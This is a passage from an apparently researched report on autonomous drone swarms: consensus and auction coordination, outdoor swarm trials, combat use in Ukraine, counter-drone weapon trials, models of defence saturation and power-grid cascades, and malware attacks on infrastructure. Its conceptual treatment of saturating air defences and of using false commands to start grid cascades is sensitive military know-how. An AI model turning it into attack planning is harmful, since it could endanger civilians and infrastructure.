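In step 1, A receives B's speed, which is 3 higher than its own, and speeds up by 1. C receives the same speed, which is 6 lower than its own, and slows down by 2. B slows down by 1 because of A and speeds up by 2 because of C, so it goes from 6 to 7. The difference between the fastest and slowest drone falls from 9 to 6 in step 1 and to 4 in step 2, and each later step cuts it by a third. The speeds converge on 7, the average of the starting speeds, although no drone calculates that average.

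According to *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control* (2015), such a rule brings a group on a fixed network with two-way links into agreement if a chain of links connects every drone to every other. If B's radio failed, A and C would carry on at different speeds. The same paper says that consensus with a leader has the same foundations as consensus without one. In the example, if A holds 3 metres a second regardless of the speeds it receives, B and C gradually slow to 3 as well. They would also slow to 3 if A were an ordinary drone with a fault that froze its reported speed at that value.

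Real drones are harder to coordinate than simulated birds because they can't change speed instantly, and the position a drone receives from its neighbour may be a second old. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) explains that these limits tend to make flocks oscillate in the air even if they are stable in simple simulations. The team therefore made alignment depend on distance. Drones close together have to fly at nearly the same velocity, while those far apart may differ more because they have room to brake. The team left out cohesion and kept the group together with virtual walls. The resulting model had 11 settings, which a supercomputer tuned by running thousands of simulated ten-minute flights.

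### How drones divide up work

Flocking keeps a group together but does not assign tasks to individual drones. One common way to assign them is an auction, in which each drone bids its estimate of the effort a task would take, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose three drones must map a village, a bridge and a farm after a landslide, one site each. Each drone bids the number of minutes it would need to reach each site.

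| | Village | Bridge | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Drone C | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The village is auctioned first, and A wins it with a bid of 2 minutes. Only B and C are still free for the bridge, and C wins it with a bid of 7. That leaves B with the farm, also at 7 minutes, for a total of 16. A computer that compared all six possible assignments would have sent A to the bridge, B to the village and C to the farm, for a total of 10 minutes.

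Auctions can waste flying time in this way, but they need little communication, since each drone sends one number per site instead of its position, battery level and route. They also make it easy to replace a lost drone. If C turns back with a weak battery, the drones auction the bridge again, and A or B can take it after finishing its own site.

The drones can run an auction without an auctioneer. Each can keep a list of the lowest bids it has heard for each site and pass the list on until all the lists match, which is again a form of consensus. If messages are lost, two drones may both conclude that they have won the same site, which on a mapping flight wastes a few minutes and some battery.

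Central control avoids the problem by doing all the calculations in one place. A central computer with up-to-date information could have found the ten-minute plan. In an experiment described in *Synergetic Control Framework for Autonomous UAV Swarm Coordination*, software on one laptop on the ground steered three quadcopters, small helicopters with four rotors. But central control depends on one station. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) note in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* that it also needs very stable communications and copes less well with growing numbers. The largest group they knew of in which a central computer planned collision-free paths in real time had 20 miniature drones, flying indoors.

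With leader-based control, one drone carries the plan and the others follow it. A person can then direct the whole group through a single link, but the followers lose their direction if the leader fails, unless they can agree on a replacement. With distributed control, every drone runs the same program, so the group can lose any one of them and continue. This requires more computing on each drone and several rounds of messages before the group agrees. Many systems combine these arrangements. For example, a person may set the destination while the drones work out how to avoid each other on the way.

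### What the outdoor flights achieved

Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters in a square area 200 to 260 metres across, at 4 to 8 metres a second. No leader or ground station sent steering commands. Position readings were off by two or three metres and messages could drop out for about a second, so the drones kept at least about 5 metres apart. They flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, sometimes around obstacles, without colliding. With its earlier system, the team had flown only ten drones, and flocking did not work above 4 metres a second.

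Some of the same researchers then attempted a harder task. Birds in a flock fly the same way, but Balázs and colleagues gave each of 100 drones its own random destinations on the edge of a circle 250 metres across. The drones flew at two heights and broadcast their position, velocity and destination ten times a second. None collided, but flight logs recovered from 97 of them show that some passed within about 1.5 metres of each other. The researchers advise anyone repeating the experiment to leave more room.

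Both of those flights took place in open air and relied on satellite positioning. In 2022 a team led by Xin Zhou at Zhejiang University in China flew ten drones through a bamboo forest, as ScienceAlert reported. According to DroneXL (2022), each drone carried stereo cameras and a computer that processed the images and communicated with the other drones. Each drone found its own way between the stems while staying coordinated with the others.

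Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used fewer drones to test more difficult conditions. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, sent an intruder drone at the group. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, deliberately gave every drone a bad command. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) tested drones without messages between them, and *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) without external positioning.

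| Study | Drones outdoors | Condition tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdoucq and colleagues | 10 | intruder flying at the group | group realigned in 5–6 seconds |
| Phillips and colleagues | 8 | command sending all to one point | all braked, no collisions |
| *Communication-Free Collective Navigation* | 5 | laser sensors, no messages | stayed together among obstacles, one trial per site |
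| *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control* | 4 | laser sensors, no external positioning | flew in unprepared surroundings |

Verdoucq and colleagues flew drones near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 kilometres an hour. Each drone responded to only two neighbours. When the drones gave little weight to alignment, the group formed a loose cluster, and when they gave it a lot of weight, the group flew like a school of fish. The group was most responsive near the transition between these two patterns, but it was also more vulnerable there to measurement errors and changes in the surroundings. The intruder in the tests was a mild opponent, because it flew straight at the middle of the group, then withdrew and waited for the drones to settle before trying again.

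The Bordeaux flights were also less decentralised than the flocking rules suggest. Each drone had its own control program, but for technical reasons the commands went through a ground station. The experiment therefore supports the flocking rules well but gives little evidence that the group could have continued without the station.

In the experiment by Phillips and colleagues, each drone calculated the region of space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. A drone braked if its region overlapped with one it received from another drone. The team ordered all eight drones to the same point at the same height to imitate a fault in the software that directs the swarm. The drones stopped short of one another and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear.

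Outdoor flights by drones that coordinate among themselves are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarm control and related problems from recent robotics and control conferences. Only 8 per cent reported any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent reported one with more than three drones. Most published claims about large swarms therefore rest on simulation or indoor tests. The 30-drone and 100-drone flights came from closely related teams in Budapest with years of practice, so other groups may find them hard to repeat.

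### What limits the size of a swarm

The radio network usually fails before the computers do. If every drone needs an update from every other, 10 drones require 90 deliveries per round and 100 drones require 9,900. Phillips and colleagues calculated that their onboard computers could check for collisions among 3,968 drones, but expected the radio network to overload with far fewer. Even with eight drones, only about 60 per cent of expected messages arrived. In one set of flights, two of the eight had much longer worst-case delays than the rest, despite identical equipment and software.

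One remedy is to have drones receive messages only from nearby drones. Balázs and colleagues used weak radios whose reception began to degrade beyond about 80 metres, so adding drones at the edge of the group did not add messages in the middle. When they simulated 5,000 drones on this principle, traffic flowed about as well as with 100. However, with 50 times as many drones there were about 270 times as many collisions, and the team would have had to slow the traffic to reduce them.

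Short status messages also need much less bandwidth than video. Balázs and colleagues estimated that 100 drones would need at most 100 kilobytes a second to share their positions and destinations. The search system in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* had to handle 70 to 120 megabits a second of video and telemetry, roughly a hundred times as much. A group that only has to avoid collisions can therefore be far larger than one that sends back video.

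Losing satellite positioning is a more serious problem for a swarm than for a single drone. An error of 3 metres may not matter to a drone flying alone, but it does if the next one is 5 metres away. Verdoucq and colleagues used corrections from a ground station to make positions accurate to within about 10 centimetres. Cameras or laser sensors can replace satellites, but they need much more computing. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), a project on equipment for small swarms, software that judged distances from camera images used 95 per cent of each drone's graphics processor. Those drones still got their positions from a motion-capture system in a room 8 metres square.

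Weight makes this trade-off worse. A stronger computer or radio draws more power, and a larger battery adds weight that the rotors must lift. Phillips and colleagues rejected better radios because the radios would have severely shortened flights. The drones at Bordeaux weighed 500 grams and flew for 15 to 20 minutes per run. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control*, the onboard computer lacked the graphics acceleration of the team's workstation, so the software could compare fewer possible paths before each move.

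Software settings that work for one group of drones may not work for a larger one. When Verdoucq and colleagues increased their simulated swarm from 10 to 20 drones, the drones needed much stronger alignment to fly in the same direction. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warned that a very large flock could press its front drones dangerously close together at a wall, as happens in a human crowd.

A swarm can usually survive the loss of a few aircraft, but extra aircraft don't protect it against a fault in the software they all share. A harmless fault of this kind occurred in the early flights by Phillips and colleagues. A calculation that should have stopped after 5 milliseconds ran for up to about 15 milliseconds on all eight drones. Before starting another round, the program checked whether any time remained instead of whether enough remained. The team found the error in the flight records and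 corrected it. If the same error had left no time to check for collisions, all eight drones would have lost that protection together.

### Light shows and military demonstrations

Balázs and colleagues report that the largest light shows had more than 5,000 drones by 2021, 50 times as many as in their own experiment. These shows avoid most of the problems above because every drone follows a preset path. But they demonstrate reliable manufacturing, accurate positioning and an ability to launch thousands of aircraft together, all of which would be useful in a mass drone attack.

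Military demonstrations are harder to interpret. The US military's Perdix test used 103 small fixed-wing aircraft, and the press release described adaptive formation flying. Judging from the published video, Vásárhelyi and colleagues thought that people had given the drones a set of targets, and that the drones chose one together and then flew to it individually. But they found no public details of how the drones communicated or avoided collisions, and could not assess the work reliably. Balázs and colleagues were also unwilling to treat a 2017 US Air Force video of 100 miniature aircraft, apparently from the same test, as a scientific result.

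Other US work has relied heavily on simulation. Scientific American describes a programme in which bombs communicate to decide which will hit which target. The programme rehearsed this tactic with a digital copy of every weapon. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let one person steer 250 drones in the air and on the ground through a mock city. Much of its work on tactics took place in a virtual environment.

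*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November 2026 that software from the company Shield AI had flown US uncrewed combat aircraft in formation for the first time. The aircraft also practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range. They are much larger and more expensive than the drones in the experiments above, so the flight is weak evidence of what cheap swarms can do. The same month, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reported a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes, ground vehicles and existing missiles. "Coordinated" does not necessarily mean that the drones adjusted to one another, because soldiers can also coordinate strikes by timing them from the ground.

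China has fought no recent war in which its forces could have tested swarm software, so evidence about its capabilities has to come from research and demonstrations. Zhou's forest flight was among the most advanced of its time, but it was a university experiment whose suggested uses included mapping and disaster relief. *A hierarchical navigation decision-making method for UAV swarms in unknown communication-constrained environments* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes partly from an institute of CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics group with a large defence business. It identifies limited computing power and limited communication between drones as the main obstacles to fast navigation in unknown surroundings, and proposes a method that needs no communication. American and European teams describe the same constraints. The paper does not document a military trial.

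### Combat use in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have used coordination software from the company Swarmer in combat. Many public accounts repeat a single Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, so they do not independently confirm its claims. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* identifies the Journal's sources as a high-ranking Ukrainian officer and representatives of the software company. Both had first-hand knowledge and an interest in making the system look effective.

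The Decoder describes a typical mission in which a person marks the area to attack and a reconnaissance drone maps a route to the Russian position. Two more drones follow with explosives, and the group determines which of them will attack and when. This meets the definition of a drone swarm, though the swarm is very small and its choice is narrow.

Operations usually involve three drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Some units had launched up to eight at once. Swarmer had tested groups of 25 and was preparing to test 100. Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines, then increasingly to strike Russian troops, equipment and infrastructure. dev.ua, relaying Swarmer's account, dates the first combat use to spring 2024, on large, heavy drones.

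The reports describe the human role differently. The Decoder says that the drones operate without ongoing human intervention, while Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports Swarmer's statement that humans approve strikes. Defense One (2025) describes the pilots as hands-off supervisors. All three descriptions can be true if a person approves the target beforehand and the software then chooses which drone strikes and when. Whether that counts as enough human control is a central question in the international talks on autonomous weapons.

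Swarmer's drones have met some of the same limits as the experimental ones. At one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, Ukrainska Pravda reports. They coordinate over short distances, which makes them less vulnerable to signal interference, but they cost more than ordinary drones, which may restrict how many the army buys. The company's chief executive told Defense One that he wanted to expand a single swarm to hundreds of drones. If every drone had to hear from every other, going from 25 to 100 drones would increase message deliveries per round from 600 to 9,900, so the software would have to restrict which drones communicate with each other.

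According to dev.ua, drones in a group can change tasks during a mission. A bomber that has dropped its load but still has battery power can switch to reconnaissance. This is a simple form of reassignment, which nobody has clearly observed in Russia's mass attacks. However, this account comes from the company's description of its product, not from an independent observer at the front.

Coordination is also of little use if individual drones misidentify targets. Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that Russia and Ukraine both struggled to get machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Both instead produced more drones that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then veered away at the last minute. In a swarm, such a mistake could spread if other drones relied on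 the first one's identification.

Judging how much coordination helps would require comparing the hit and loss rates of Swarmer's drones with those of individually piloted drones used against similar targets. A modest benefit is plausible even without large swarms, since one operator can manage several aircraft. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that concentrating on fully autonomous swarms overlooks such near-term gains. It presents partial automation in Ukraine as a possible step towards the combat swarm, which a Ukrainian specialist quoted in the paper described as "the holy grail".

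## Models of how defences are overwhelmed and failures spread

Drones can overwhelm a defence without coordinating if more of them arrive than it can engage. Beyond that point, the number that get through rises steeply. Whether they then cause a blackout depends on the power grid, where the loss of one line can overload others. Mathematical models describe the general pattern of both processes well, but their exact results depend on assumptions that weapons trials and grid studies only partly support.

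### How many drones get through

Suppose 100 drones attack, and the defence stops each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average, ten get through. The chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. For an even chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need to stop each drone with probability 0.993.

Now suppose the defence has time to engage only 60 of the drones. It stops 54 of those, and the other 6 get through along with the 40 it never engaged, for a total of 46. Each drone up to the sixtieth adds 0.1 to the expected number that get through, and each one after that adds 1. A defender in this position gains more from capacity than from accuracy. Raising the hit rate from 90 to 95 per cent would stop three more drones, while engaging ten more drones at the old hit rate would stop nine more.

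The 0.003 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each interception is independent of the others. A defence could instead stop every drone on nine nights out of ten and none on the tenth, when fog blinds its sensors. It would still stop an average of 90 of the 100 drones per attack, but the chance of a night with no leakage would be 90 per cent, and on the bad night all 100 drones would get through. Wartime interception rates, such as the 75 per cent that Ukraine reported for October 2026, are averages, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these two defences.

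### What the salvo model adds

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, described fleets that fire missiles at each other in bursts, or salvos. Each ship has three properties, which Armstrong (2003), in *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models*, defines. Offensive power is the number of well-aimed rounds it fires, defensive power is the number of incoming rounds it stops, and staying power is the number of hits that put it out of action. For a one-sided drone attack on a group of sites, the model reduces to one line:

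sites lost = (drones − sites × defensive power) ÷ staying power

The answer can range from zero to the number of sites. Suppose a defender has six sites, each of which can stop ten drones per attack and goes out of service after five hits.

| Drones in one attack | Drones that get through | Sites lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 15 | 3 |
| 90 | 30 | 6 |

In this model, increasing the number of drones by half takes the defender from no losses to total loss. Sites that can withstand more hits reduce this effect. If blast walls and spare equipment let each site take ten hits, 90 drones would put three sites out of service instead of six. Losses also weaken the defence against later attacks. After the 75-drone attack, the three remaining sites can stop only 30 drones, so a second attack of 45, which would have failed against all six sites, puts all three out of service. Quick repairs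 between attacks therefore help the defence as well as the power supply.

The equation treats all the defences as one pool, as if every interceptor could protect every site. *Punching Combat's Equations* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991) objected to a related assumption, that a fleet which loses half its ships loses exactly half its defensive firepower. The assumption is reasonable for ships that protect each other with missiles, but not for decoys and electronic countermeasures. In the model, each site also stops exactly ten drones every time. Later researchers replaced such fixed values with random ones, which turns the sharp threshold into a range of likely outcomes. Hughes offered the model for exploratory analysis, mainly to compare forces of equal cost.

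A more detailed model does not necessarily give more reliable numbers. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the movement of every attacker and defender to calculate how many defending drones would protect a valuable target from a swarm of 50. When the attackers' weapons reached 10 per cent further than the defenders', three versions of the model gave 21, 52 and 65. The figure of 21 came from an error that the team wanted to expose, which they call "ghost herding", in which attackers keep steering away from defenders that they have almost certainly destroyed.

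The two better versions matched random simulations of a larger battle fairly well but still disagreed with each other. When the defenders had the longer range, the number of defenders required fell from 52 to 37 in one version and from 65 to 30 in the other. All three versions have a threshold at which the defence starts to succeed, which is a good reason to believe that thresholds exist. Any particular number of defenders is hard to trust, however, because a small change in weapon range can halve it.

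### What it costs to stop a drone

Suppose that 100 drones costing $50,000 each attack a power station, and that each drone that gets through does $2 million of damage. The defender fires one $500,000 interceptor at each drone. The attacker has spent $5 million and the defender $50 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is ten. By that measure the defender is losing badly, but the ratio leaves out the damage that the interceptors prevent.

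| | No defence | 90 per cent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | $0 | $50 million |
| Damage | $200 million | $20 million |
| Defender's total cost | $200 million | $70 million |

Firing leaves the defender $130 million better off. Firing at a single drone is worthwhile if the interceptor costs less than the chance of a hit multiplied by the damage a hit prevents, here 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.8 million. If the drone were heading for an empty field, the defender should let it land. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* reports that Israel did something similar in October 2024, when it saved interceptors by letting through some Iranian missiles that it judged less destructive.

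The usual real-world example is the Red Sea, where Western navies have shot down Houthi drones and missiles. JAPCC's *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* estimates that the navies' missiles cost between 2 and 100 times as much as the weapons they stopped. *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such comparisons leave out the value of the merchant ships being protected, on a route that carried about 10 per cent of world seaborne trade in 2023.

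This objection is right about a single night but weaker over a long war, because a defender can run out of interceptors even if each one was worth firing. With 300 in stock, 20 new ones a month and 100 used a month, the stock lasts less than four months. After that, the defender is short of interceptors, however valuable the power station is. War on the Rocks cites an analysis that found that by April 2026 the United States had used nearly half its Patriot interceptors and more than half of its THAAD interceptors, which are built to stop ballistic missiles, in the war with Iran. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* found that Iran used drones partly to make defenders spend costly interceptors. An interceptor fired at a drone is also no longer available to stop a ballistic missile. Even the Modern War Institute article, which defends expensive interceptors, says that firing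 a Patriot at a $500 drone is unsustainable.

Interceptor drones can make stopping a Shahed cheaper than launching one, at least before counting radars and crews. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed 68 per cent of the time on average, according to President Zelensky's figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. The Insider reports that stopping one Shahed takes up to two interceptors. If each attempt is independent, two would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, for at most $10,000. Estimates of a Shahed's price are higher, from $15,000 in C4ISRNET's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) to more than $100,000 in UNITED24 Media's article. The newer jet-powered Shaheds are harder to catch, so the 68 per cent success rate may not apply to them.

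### What trials of counter-drone weapons have shown

These models depend most on hit rates and capacity, which can be measured in trials. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) describes the use of a US Army laser at the country's southern border, and Defense Daily's *HELIOS Shipboard Laser System Successfully Tested In Counter-UAS Uses* describes a naval laser test. Other weapons disable a drone's electronics with microwaves or radio waves. Epirus (2025), an American manufacturer, published the results of its own microwave demonstration. Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* covers trials in Wales, and *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters* (Barton, 2026) covers a later version of the same British weapon.

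| Weapon | Source | Targets | Reported result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | C4ISRNET | one drone at a time | hits and misses | many drones at once |
| US Army laser | Lopez | 3 drones | stopped all 3 | large numbers |
| US Navy laser | Defense Daily | 4 drones | success, by the maker's account | large numbers |
| Leonidas microwave weapon | Epirus | 61 drones, 49 of them together | disabled all 61 | range, larger drones |
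| British radio-frequency weapon | Defence Equipment & Support | over 100 drones across all trials | stopped two swarms in one engagement | range beyond 1 km |
| RapidDestroyer | Barton | small quadcopters, one at a time | downed 80 | groups of drones |

In Latvia, a Swedish interceptor came close enough to its target for a kill on two passes out of three. A Latvian interceptor failed, but a faster version later succeeded. Light rain reduced visibility across the range, and one company's chief executive said that cloud and sun can hamper detection by camera. Two German firms showed faster aircraft meant for high-flying or jet-powered drones, but neither attempted an interception. These results are consistent with a hit rate like Ukraine's 68 per cent, but there were too few passes to rule out many other rates.

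Gun ammunition is much cheaper than missiles, but guns have a short range. CSIS reports that the destroyer USS Gravely, a ship worth roughly $2 billion, used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within a mile of it in the Red Sea. At that distance, the crew had little chance to fire again if the gun had missed. This single combat interception is weak evidence of how a gun would cope with dozens of drones.

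Lasers need electricity instead of ammunition, so a US official quoted by Lopez credits them with "deep magazines". But a laser has limited time to hit drones that arrive together. If it reaches 3 kilometres and needs five seconds per drone, it can stop eight drones flying at 250 kilometres an hour, which cross that distance in 43 seconds. At 500 kilometres an hour, it can stop four. The US Army has also struggled to turn laser prototypes into standard equipment. It retired prototypes of a vehicle-mounted laser in June 2025 and dropped plans to make that design a regular programme, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Defence Blog's *US Army tests laser air defense system in combat zones* reports the office's earlier warning that nobody could fully validate the laser's effectiveness without proper scientific evaluation.

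Microwave weapons come closest to removing the capacity limit, because one pulse can hit many drones. Epirus's weapon disabled all 61 of its target drones, but in only seven separate engagements, and a single pulse disabled 49 of them. A weapon that worked in two engagements out of three would succeed seven times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The company also arranged the event for spectators, within the site's range restrictions. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes the 49 as small quadcopters similar to commercial ones. Epirus calls them a swarm but does not say that they adjusted to one another in flight.

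Results from official trials have been less uniform. Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems* reported that three makers' microwave weapons had "varying degrees of success" in a Pentagon test in Arizona. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command announced that the Army had defeated drone swarms in a tropical climate, but the Army used a microwave weapon alongside a second counter-drone system, so the result does not show how well either works alone.

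Short range is the clearest weakness. The British weapon reaches up to 1 kilometre, a distance a conventional Shahed can cross in about 14 seconds and a jet-powered one in 7 or 8. A soldier who used it wanted more range and power. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) reports that fog and storms weaken some directed-energy weapons, the class that includes lasers and microwaves.

The pence-per-shot estimate for the British weapon leaves out the cost of buying and maintaining it. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the US military's counter-drone task force, told reporters that lasers and microwaves can defeat drones, but that the services still need to learn how to use them on a working base and what they cost. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy 'shoot-off' amid governmentwide counter-drone push* (2026) describes his plan to have ordinary troops run the weapons at five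 bases for a year, which should give better evidence than another demonstration. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* reports that the Coyote, an American interceptor, was regularly hitting targets in tests by 2020, but that three years later a drone got past it in Syria and injured several allied fighters.

### Whether coordination changes the sums

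Neither the leakage calculation nor Hughes's equation has a term for coordination, and numbers alone can saturate a defence without it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarming as not yet fully mature and notes that aerial swarms may be designed to succeed through saturation rather than precision.

Coordination could still increase the damage done by the drones that get through. Suppose a defender guards ten sites against 100 drones, ten aimed at each, and one hit puts a site out of service. If the defence stops 90 per cent, ten drones get through on average, but some sites take several hits and others none, so the defender loses about 6.5 sites. If the surviving drones could divide the sites among themselves perfectly, the average loss would rise to about 8.8. Without coordination, the attacker would need around 200 drones to do as much damage.

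Coordination gives the attacker almost no advantage once the defence is saturated. If the defence can engage only 60 of the 100 drones, about 46 get through and the defender loses practically all ten sites, whether or not the drones coordinate. Coordination would therefore matter most against a strong defence with spare capacity. Even in that case, the calculation assumes flawless communication and surviving drones that can reach any site, which is more than combat swarms in Ukraine have demonstrated.

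Coordination among attackers may also help the defender. Walton and colleagues' simulated attackers stay near one another and steer away from defenders, so the defenders can herd them as well as shoot them. The attackers flock in all three versions of the model, so comparing the versions does not show whether flocking helps them on balance.

### How one failure becomes a blackout

Suppose three identical power lines supply a city with 240 megawatts. Each carries 80 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one line trips, meaning that a protective switch disconnects it, the other two must carry 120 megawatts each. They overload and trip too, so one fault cuts off the city's whole supply.

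Grid planners guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires a system of N components to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. Here the rule would cap the flow at 200 megawatts. Each line would normally carry about 67 megawatts, and if one tripped, the other two would carry 100 each. The city would have to get the other 40 megawatts locally or use less power.

The basic N-1 rule does not cover two losses at once. After the first trip, operators must cut the flow to 100 megawatts before the city is safe against a second. They usually have time to do this after an ordinary fault, but may not during a mass drone attack, which can damage several components within minutes.

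Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that electricity spreads over all available paths according to physical laws, so the load on a real grid does not simply move to the neighbouring line and the next component to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Models that treat a grid only as a pattern of points and links do not capture this.

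Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, removed up to ten points at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test network. For each simulation they calculated how far the damage cut consumers off from generators on a map of the network, and how large the blackout was once power had re-routed and overloaded lines had tripped. The correlation between the two was only 0.48, so the map-based measure accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances that looked minor on the map produced very large blackouts.

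The choice of model could therefore misdirect spending on protection. An earlier study of network shape argued that attacks on substations carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures. In Hines and colleagues' simulations, losing ten such substations blacked out about 5 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten chosen at random. Their benchmark was a simplified simulation, not a record of historical blackouts, but it included the overloads that the map-based measures left out.

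### Power and communications that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) is the best-known warning about linked infrastructure. It models a power network and a communications network in which every point depends on exactly one point in the other. For example, a power station needs a computer to control it, and the computer needs the station's electricity.

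The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random and the computers that depend on them fail too. The power and computer networks each break into fragments. Any point outside the largest connected group in its network stops working, which causes its partner in the other network to fail and may break that network into smaller pieces. The process repeats until no more points fail.

For random networks with an average of four links per point, the theory behind the model predicts that a single network keeps a large connected group until about 75 per cent of its points are lost, while the linked pair collapses at about 39 per cent. Just before that threshold, nearly a third of the points still work, and just after it almost none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abruptness as the main difference from isolated networks, which break up continuously.

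Korkali and colleagues tested whether linking a power grid to a communications network makes blackouts worse, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 points, 5 per cent of which failed at random. They added the flow of power and had the communications network report overloads, so that a control centre could adjust supply and demand before more lines tripped. The communications had reliable batteries in one version of the model and could fail when the local power did in another. In both versions, linking more of the grid to the communications network made blackouts smaller. Buldyrev and colleagues' model, run on the same grid, gave the opposite result, and the grid was safest with no links at all.

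The disagreement is about what happens when a control link fails. Korkali and colleagues also tested a model in which losing a communications point immediately shut down the matching part of the grid, and in that model more links did make failures worse. They considered that case extreme and contrary to industry design standards. Their objection is persuasive for well-designed systems, because equipment at a site can often keep running without its control centre, as the water tank with its own PLC does. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also consider power-flow equations essential. They propose a control method that first identifies unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that no line overloads and the communications equipment still connected stays on.

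An attack would do more damage to these systems than the failures Korkali and colleagues tested, which were random and left the control centre issuing only helpful commands. An intruder who could send false commands could use the links that help contain a cascade to start one.

Korkali and colleagues also found that, as damage increased, a power grid on its own degraded more gradually than in simpler network models. Ukraine's long daily power cuts are closer to this gradual decline than to an abrupt collapse.

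## Documented intrusions carried out largely by software or AI

Since about 2010, malware following instructions written by people has broken machines and cut off electricity without an operator. AI agents can now do much of the work inside an office network that used to require a skilled hacker. But investigators have not publicly described any malicious attack in which AI disrupted physical equipment. Official accounts of the cyber attacks that interrupted water and power services in 2026 do not attribute them to AI.

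### Malware that needed no operator

Three well-known attacks ran by themselves once people had released or scheduled them.

| | Stuxnet | Industroyer | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | found in 2010 | December 2016 | June 2017 |
| What ran unattended | finding its target, changing centrifuge speeds, hiding the change | opening circuit breakers at a set time | spreading between computers and wiping them |
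| What people did | studied the plant, wrote the code, got it inside | broke into the network, chose the time | hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software |
| Physical effect | about 1,000 centrifuges broken, by an outside estimate | about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity lost for an hour | none directly, but ports and factories stopped |
| Main early analysts | VirusBlokAda, Symantec | ESET, Dragos | ESET, Cisco |
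| Attribution | United States and Israel in press accounts, never officially acknowledged | US charges against Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 | Russian military, according to the US, UK and allies in 2018; same US charges |

Stuxnet had to work unattended because the Iranian centrifuges were not connected to the internet. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers worldwide. Stuxnet left nearly all of them undamaged because it acted only where it found the particular arrangement of equipment its makers had studied.

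Industroyer automated work that hackers had done by hand a year earlier. In December 2015, intruders took over control screens at Ukrainian power companies and opened breakers while the staff watched, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The automated attack of 2016 caused a shorter outage. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to damage equipment when engineers restored the power, but failed because of mistakes in the code. A program with fixed instructions can't detect such mistakes and switch to another method.

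NotPetya had almost no targeting. It wiped office computers far outside Ukraine, including some at the Russian oil company Rosneft, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, and its port terminals stopped although nobody had tampered with the cranes' controls. Staff at Chernobyl measured radiation by hand for a time. The attack shows that the makers of automated malware can lose control of the damage it does, whatever they intended for victims in other countries.

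### A substation attack on the day of missile strikes

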